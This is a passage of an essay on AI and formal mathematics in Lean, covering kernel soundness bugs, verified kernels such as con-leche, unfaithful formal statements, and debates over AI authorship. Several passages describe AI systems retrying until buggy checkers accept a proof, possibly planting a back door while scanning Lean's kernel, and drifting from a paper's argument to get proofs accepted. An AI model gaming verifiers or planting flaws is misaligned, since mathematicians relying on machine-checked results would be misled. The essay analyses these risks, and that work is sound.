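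The proof was worthless because it relied on a soundness bug. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) writes that another user reduced the proof to a short proof of a plain contradiction and reported it on 28 July, and that the developers had a fix within an hour. He stresses that the fault was a programming mistake and that Lean's logic is sound. He found that the two checkers had failed for unrelated reasons. The maintainers of nanoda had already fixed its fault, but Kumar's file had passed a week-old version. De Moura concludes that independent checking still works if people keep both programs up to date.

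The episode does weaken the calculation with pⁿ, which assumes that failures coincide only by chance. An AI that keeps trying until every checker accepts its output is in effect searching for a case where they all fail together. Kumar thinks the timing was accidental, but he cannot rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's fault. Checkers can also fail together because they share a design. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official kernel because that part of its design was copied from the kernel.

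Lawrence Paulson, who built Sledgehammer, writes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a soundness error that a kernel had missed. He blames such errors on building features such as inductive types into the kernel. HOL Light and Isabelle instead derive these features from a few basic axioms, which is tedious, but a mistake in that code cannot make the system inconsistent. He recommends HOL Light or its relative HOL4 to anyone who cares most about soundness, but admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

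De Moura partly answered Paulson on independent checkers in an account published two days later. An OpenAI researcher had used a specialized AI to search Lean's kernel and found several more programming mistakes, all of which the independent checker nanoda caught. The evidence favours Paulson and Hales's 2018 view on the design of the kernel. The Collatz bug was in the code for nested inductive types, which are closely related to the feature Hales had complained about.

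Faults outside the kernel can also matter. In September the security firm Trail of Bits showed Lean apparently accepting a tiny "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) traces this behavior to a fault in a low-level text-handling function, and Lean's developers have since repaired the fault.

### Verified kernels

On 15 October 2026, six days after Hales's guest post, Lean's developers released a version with four additional kernels. The most important is con-leche, the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote both the program and the proof under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner. The proof shows that any collection of definitions and proofs that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. A contradiction has no model, so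 con-leche cannot accept one, provided that the set theory is consistent and the computer runs the program correctly. Con-leche checks all of mathlib in about 100 seconds.

The compiler that turns con-leche into machine code could still have a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate the kernel into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. Lean's compiler and Rust's are very unlikely to share a fault, so de Moura recommends using both kernels. He admits that the current method of checking with outside kernels does not scale to the largest projects, one of which already exceeds 50 million lines.

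According to Huxiu's *陶哲轩在“害怕”什么？* (2026), a Chinese press report on his post, Hales asked how anyone could show that an AI that had scanned Lean's kernel for faults had not left a hidden flaw or even a back door. Con-leche is a good partial answer. Its author's honesty does not matter, because a back door that let con-leche accept a contradiction would make the consistency theorem false. But the official kernel, which AI had scanned, checked the proof of that theorem. The same doubt therefore applies to the official kernel, though an attacker would now have to hide a fault there and also exploit it in con-leche's proof.

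### Faithful statements

No kernel can tell whether a statement means what its author intended. In Lean, for instance, one can prove that n − (n + 1) = 0 for every natural number n. On paper the answer is −1, but −1 is not a natural number, and Lean's subtraction has to return one. It works by stepping down one at a time and staying at 0 once it gets there:

- 2 − 1 = 1
- 2 − 2 = 0
- 2 − 3 = 0

The theorem is true of this operation, which differs from ordinary subtraction. The same convention makes some familiar laws false. For example, subtracting 3 from 2 and then adding 3 back gives 3, not 2. An author who means ordinary subtraction has to use the integers or add the condition that the second number is no larger than the first.

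Bastounis and colleagues give an example with a different default value. Suppose a textbook defines n as the least natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. There is no such number, because x = n, y = 0 is always a solution. Lean's standard operation for "the least element" returns 0 when no such element exists, so a translation can set n = 0. Lean then accepts proofs about this n, even though no number fits the textbook's definition.

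They also prove that no program can decide in general whether such definitions refer to anything, even if it is given a solution to the halting problem, the classic example of a task no computer can perform. They take this to show that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. The result concerns the worst case, so it does not show that AI will do badly on ordinary papers. It also applies to human readers if they are no better than computers at such problems.

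The practical evidence is more worrying. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users' reactions to Meta's formalization of 26 textbooks, one of the milestones on Hales's list. The project reported formalizing 56% of one book's target statements. Jack McCarthy examined that book's formalization and could not find a target statement without a fatal error. Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful.

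### Buzzard's tests

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its AI, 290 of them with Lean code. Kevin Buzzard explains how to judge such code in his Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The first step, he says, is to check whether the formal statement matches the one in the paper. His example is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement, though nobody could prove it.

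A mistake that makes a statement false will therefore be exposed when the proof fails. The dangerous mistakes make the statement weaker or easier to prove. In about 38 of OpenAI's 290 cases, the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. Buzzard notes that OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the main theorem.

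Comparing statements can take a lot of work. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills thousands of pages. The definitions behind the formal statement take around 5,600 lines of AI-written code, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. The proof is good evidence that no wrong definition left a group off the list, since that would make the theorem false. But it does not rule out a definition that made the list too broad, because a theorem saying that every finite simple group is on the list would still be true and provable.

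Buzzard also asks whether the code compiles, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors. When Anthropic asked him to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic lent him a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which it compiled. He has no reason to think OpenAI's results would fail his tests, but nobody has yet run the tests on many of those results.

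### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Even when the statement is right and the code compiles, the Lean proof may not be the proof in the paper. Bastounis and colleagues gave a chatbot a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The bad proof relied on factoring the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because this product is −1 at x = 0, while the polynomial is 1. The chatbot returned a correct Lean proof that used the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who relied on the Lean code to check the original proof would have accepted it by mistake.

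They argue that something similar happened with OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. OpenAI published a paper together with Lean files, which establish that a fluid under an external force can break down in finite time, according to *Formalization of the Galerkin Construction for the Two-Dimensional Navier–Stokes Equations in Lean* (2026). Bastounis and colleagues compared two steps in detail:

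- In one lemma, the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the data. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, which makes it weaker.
- In a later bound on the effect of pressure, the paper uses only a measure of the difference between two flows. The Lean version also involves the gradient of that difference, and reaches its bound by a different argument.

Neither example shows a mistake in the paper. Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether the paper's proof is correct, and they accept that the Lean code proves the theorem. They argue that the code does not verify the paper's own argument. The Lean proof uses its own versions of both bounds, so the differences do not affect its proof of the main theorem. But a mathematician who wants to use the paper's sharper bound cannot cite the Lean files as support and has to check the paper's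 argument.

This happens because the AI revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts a proof of the theorem, and nothing in that procedure rewards it for following the paper. If the paper contains an error, departing from it can help the AI get a proof accepted. Bastounis and colleagues argue that translating the finished Lean proof back into English would not solve the problem, because somebody would have to check the translation.

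## What mathematicians will do, and who counts as an author

On a slide from May 2019, Hales wrote "Computers were once human" and then "Referees were once human". Until the middle of the twentieth century, a computer was a person whose job was to calculate, and Hales was suggesting that machines would take over refereeing in the same way. He has also welcomed machines as formalizers and, by one account, as authors. He has said much less about what would be left for mathematicians to do.

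### Refereeing

Hales had been blunter in August 2014, when his team finished Flyspeck. "This technology cuts the mathematical referees out of the verification process," he told New Scientist, adding that their opinion about the proof's correctness "no longer matters". The remark is understandable, since twelve referees had failed to certify his own proof. He had met the opposite view in 2008, when the mathematician Reuben Hersh complained that the story of the Kepler proof undermined a common faith that competent specialists can always settle by consensus whether a proof is correct. In a reply forwarded to a mailing list under the heading *Hersh on Flyspeck*, Hales said he was happy to have doubters, because the more there were, "the sweeter the success".

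A blog post on the philosophy of mathematics, *Is the human referee becoming expendable in mathematics?* (2014), quotes the New Scientist remark and calls Hales's optimism a bit excessive. It objects that somebody has to check the checkers, and that a good proof also shows why its conclusion is true. Its third objection, which has held up best, is that somebody has to judge whether the formal version of a proof matches the informal one. The post allows that Hales may have meant only that people and machines would share the work.

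His remark was about correctness, but referees also judge whether a result is new and interesting, and whether the paper credits earlier work. In the texts consulted, Hales does not say who should make these judgments once machines check the proofs.

### Formalizing and proving

Formalizing is the job Hales is happiest to hand over to AI. In his guest post, he describes the work on Flyspeck as "human labor" and autoformalization as a dream come true for many in the field. The work no longer requires a specialist. The mathematician Timothy Gowers writes in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, a blog post of July 2026, that he had just used an AI system to formalize a complicated paper without knowing any Lean.

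Hales has been less explicit about proving. Of the three quotations that open his 2013 essay, one called mathematics the human mind "at the extreme limit of its capacity". In another, Alan Turing suggested that if a brain can do something, doing it with a machine may not be so hard after all. Hales did not expect such a machine soon, but AI systems now regularly prove new theorems. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) reports a controlled test on ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. Expert referees passed at least one AI solution for seven of the ten, and each problem cost tens to hundreds of dollars.

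In October, OpenAI released 722 papers. In *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, a guest post on Tao's blog, Calegari (2026) writes that AI is now "undeniably capable" of groundbreaking work in many areas of mathematics. He also finds the papers "atrociously written", says they violate the community's expectations of attribution, and notes that some are wrong.

### Choosing and explaining

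In the texts consulted, Hales does not say who should choose the problems. He wanted his database of formal abstracts to help programs suggest conjectures, so he cannot have meant to reserve the choice entirely for people. The Leiden Declaration (2026), a statement on AI and mathematics, warns that companies may steer research toward questions that suit their machines. Gowers is less worried because, he says, when a company solves a problem that mathematicians find dull, the mathematicians point out what it has not solved, and the company takes that as a challenge.

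Hales has asked whether formalization can help people understand the statements of hard conjectures, but he has written little about who will explain the proofs. Gowers considers a case where one person gets an AI to solve an important open problem in a single attempt, and another works through the solution and explains it so that others can learn from it. He thinks the second person should get most of the credit, in the form of the gratitude people feel toward the writer of a beautiful textbook. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, similarly proposes academic credit for new and compelling "motivated explanations".

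Credit for explaining would be hard to administer. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), the economist Robin Hanson proposed rewarding people who fill in gaps in understanding after an AI has proved a theorem, but withdrew the idea within hours. He reasoned that mathematicians have long experience of agreeing on whether a proof is right, but few ways of agreeing on anything else. Gowers raises a further doubt about his own proposal, that an AI may soon be able to write the ideal textbook for each reader. Explaining would then not be a specifically human job either.

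### Can an AI be an author?

The Leiden Declaration, which grew out of a September 2025 workshop in Leiden, appeared on 2 June 2026. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it. Under the heading "Affirm the humanity of authorship", it states that credit and responsibility belong to humans and "should not be given to automated systems". It adds that AI may obscure the collective human labour behind a result but does not replace that labour. A separate recommendation makes the human authors solely responsible for the correctness of published work and its citations, whatever tools they used.

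Hales's objection is known only through Michael Harris, a Columbia mathematician who helped write the declaration and ran into Hales at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia in July 2026. Harris wrote in Silicon Reckoner that Hales gave the passage on authorship as one of his reasons for not endorsing the declaration, and cited the counterexample to the Erdős unit distance conjecture as a result whose legitimate author is an AI.

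The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. In a large square grid with spacing 1, almost every point has four neighbours at distance 1, which gives about 2n pairs. Shrinking the grid by a factor of five raises the count to about 6n. Points that used to be 5 apart are now 1 apart, and there are twelve ways to move a distance of 5 on the original grid, either 5 steps along a row or column, or 3 steps along one and 4 along the other. Some other distances can be reached in still more ways, so with larger grids the count can grow slightly faster than any fixed multiple of n. Paul Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for every ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. An OpenAI model refuted this by finding a way to get more than n^(1+ε) pairs for some fixed ε > 0 and infinitely many n.

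Humans developed the difficult mathematics that the model used, and Gowers says some mathematicians did "a wonderful job" of explaining its proof. But nobody has credited the solution itself to a human, and Gowers thinks nobody should. He imagines a future AI that reads the literature, solves the problems it finds there and formalizes its solutions, leaving no serious doubt that they are correct. A human would then have nothing to take credit or responsibility for.

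Gowers argues in his post that a human should not get the credit, and he suspects that people may eventually stop attaching names to theorems, much as most stars have no names. Harris takes him to mean that an AI should be able to count as an author, but Gowers is more cautious than that. If Harris has reported Hales correctly, Hales goes further than Gowers.

Harris replies that authorship is a social convention, so no example can settle who qualifies. Particle physicists have had to invent their own rules. In 1988 a collaboration at Stanford made all its physicists authors of its physics papers, and in 1994 one at Fermilab required twelve hours of work a week. Harris thinks an author must intend to be one. If falling blocks happened to spell out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, they would not be its author. He doubts that an AI has such intentions, and asks why it would want to be a mathematician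 instead of a TikTok influencer.

Harris is right that mathematicians have to choose a rule, and he admits that his own test of intention is irrelevant when the choice is political. But there can still be good reasons to prefer one rule to another. A rule that made someone sign as author of a proof they did not find would make the paper's statement of authorship false. OpenAI makes a similar argument, though it has an obvious interest in getting credit.

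The case for human responsibility is stronger than the case for human credit. Even a formally verified paper can contain an unfaithful statement or fail to credit people whose ideas it used, and somebody has to answer for such problems and correct them. Gowers's thought experiment removes doubts about correctness but not these problems. The declaration assigns credit and responsibility together, but a journal could separate them by naming the AI as the source of the proof and a person as responsible for the paper.

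### Harris's refusal

Harris and Hales met again at the congress, after a panel on AI for mathematics. Harris had been considering a ban on formalizing his future papers, because he considers the formalization of research "(almost always) stultifying and a waste of time". He knew he could not enforce the ban, but he wanted to show that people can still make decisions about the future of mathematics. Hales called this irresponsible. By Harris's account, Hales suggested that such an example would ultimately license industry to build bridges that collapse and airplanes that crash, but had no time to explain his reasoning.

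Hales later explained that he had not literally meant bridges and airplanes, and mentioned notorious software bugs that had caused disasters or could have. His 2016 slides make the same argument, that mathematicians set standards for other fields. The argument is weak when applied to one number theorist's papers, since a software company is unlikely to drop its checks because of him. Harris also accepts formalization for verifying software, but he fears that its main uses will be in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

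His earlier essay *The Central Dogma of Mathematical Formalism* calls formalism a legitimate personal value and objects only when people treat it as universal. But a ban would impose his own values on readers who want to check his theorems before relying on them. A ban also fits awkwardly with the declaration he helped to write, which asks mathematicians to make reviewing easier by "providing formal proofs where feasible and appropriate".

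### Reliability and understanding

Hales values mathematics above all for its reliability. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, think this view misunderstands the purpose of a proof. In 1979 they and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticizing, generalizing and using its proof. In November 2026 they applied this argument to OpenAI's 722 papers. They write that human attention is limited and that a machine proof nobody can read never goes through this process. They conclude that such a proof "fails to function as a proof at all" and conveys only a single bit of information, verified or not verified.

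One of their examples is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces: the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is 2. For a cube this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside has twice as many of each, which gives 4, and a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0. Euler had no precise definition that excluded such shapes, and mathematicians argued for another century before they found one. A proof assistant would have exposed the problem sooner, but mathematicians would still have had to decide which definition was worth having.

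DeMillo and Lipton are less convincing when they predict that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems. By the time they wrote, formal provers had already verified the Kepler conjecture and Fermat's Last Theorem. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) offers a more defensible reading of the 1979 paper, in which mechanical checking can work but only readers can make mathematics trustworthy. The Kepler conjecture counts against even this version, because the computer gave the yes-or-no verdict that the proof's expert readers had been unable to supply.

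Tao's lecture at the same congress leaves more room for Hales. Tao assumes that AI will soon do a reasonable share of research mathematics and asks what mathematicians want from it. They want to solve problems, but also to build theories, understand the world, train students and create things of lasting beauty. These goals used to advance together, so the number of problems solved was a fair measure of the rest. An AI that pursues only solved problems can break the connection. Tao therefore divides problem solving into five stages:

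1. Somebody finds a proof.
2. Somebody verifies it.
3. Somebody explains it clearly.
4. Other mathematicians digest and accept it.
5. The result enters the textbooks, in its natural generality and with the right proof instead of the first one.

Hales's work belongs mainly to the second stage, and Tao does not dispute its value. But Tao thinks the fourth stage must keep human referees and that the fifth is the most valuable. He also warns against explanations that are too smooth. When human authors find a step hard, they usually show it with an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which tells readers where to slow down.

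Hales's goal depends on these later stages. He wants mathematics to support science, but engineers and physicists seldom read research papers. Tao says they "want the textbooks" in the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*. Hales has served both purposes, since Flyspeck came with a book for human readers. DeMillo and Lipton do not want to outlaw Lean proofs, but they ask AI companies to send someone to a mathematics meeting to present a result and answer questions. Tao's similar rule of thumb is that nobody should publish a result unless its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. The unit distance counterexample could pass either test if the people who explained it gave the talk, even though they did not find it.

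The positions conflict when a proof has passed every check but nobody can explain it. Tao would call it incomplete, and DeMillo and Lipton would not call it a proof. Peter Sarnak of Princeton makes a similar distinction about the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Mathematicians proved it with AI in November 2026, but in Xinhua's *Acclaimed mathematician stresses human understanding of math in AI era* (2026), Sarnak says only that it has "been verified", because he thinks a theorem is something people can understand, explain and "put in a lecture".

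A verified result can be useful before anyone understands its proof. In 1901 Helge von Koch showed that, if the Riemann hypothesis is true, a standard estimate of the number of primes up to x is off by at most a constant times √x log x. Once a proof of the hypothesis is verified, that bound holds unconditionally, and other mathematicians can build on it while they work out why the hypothesis is true.
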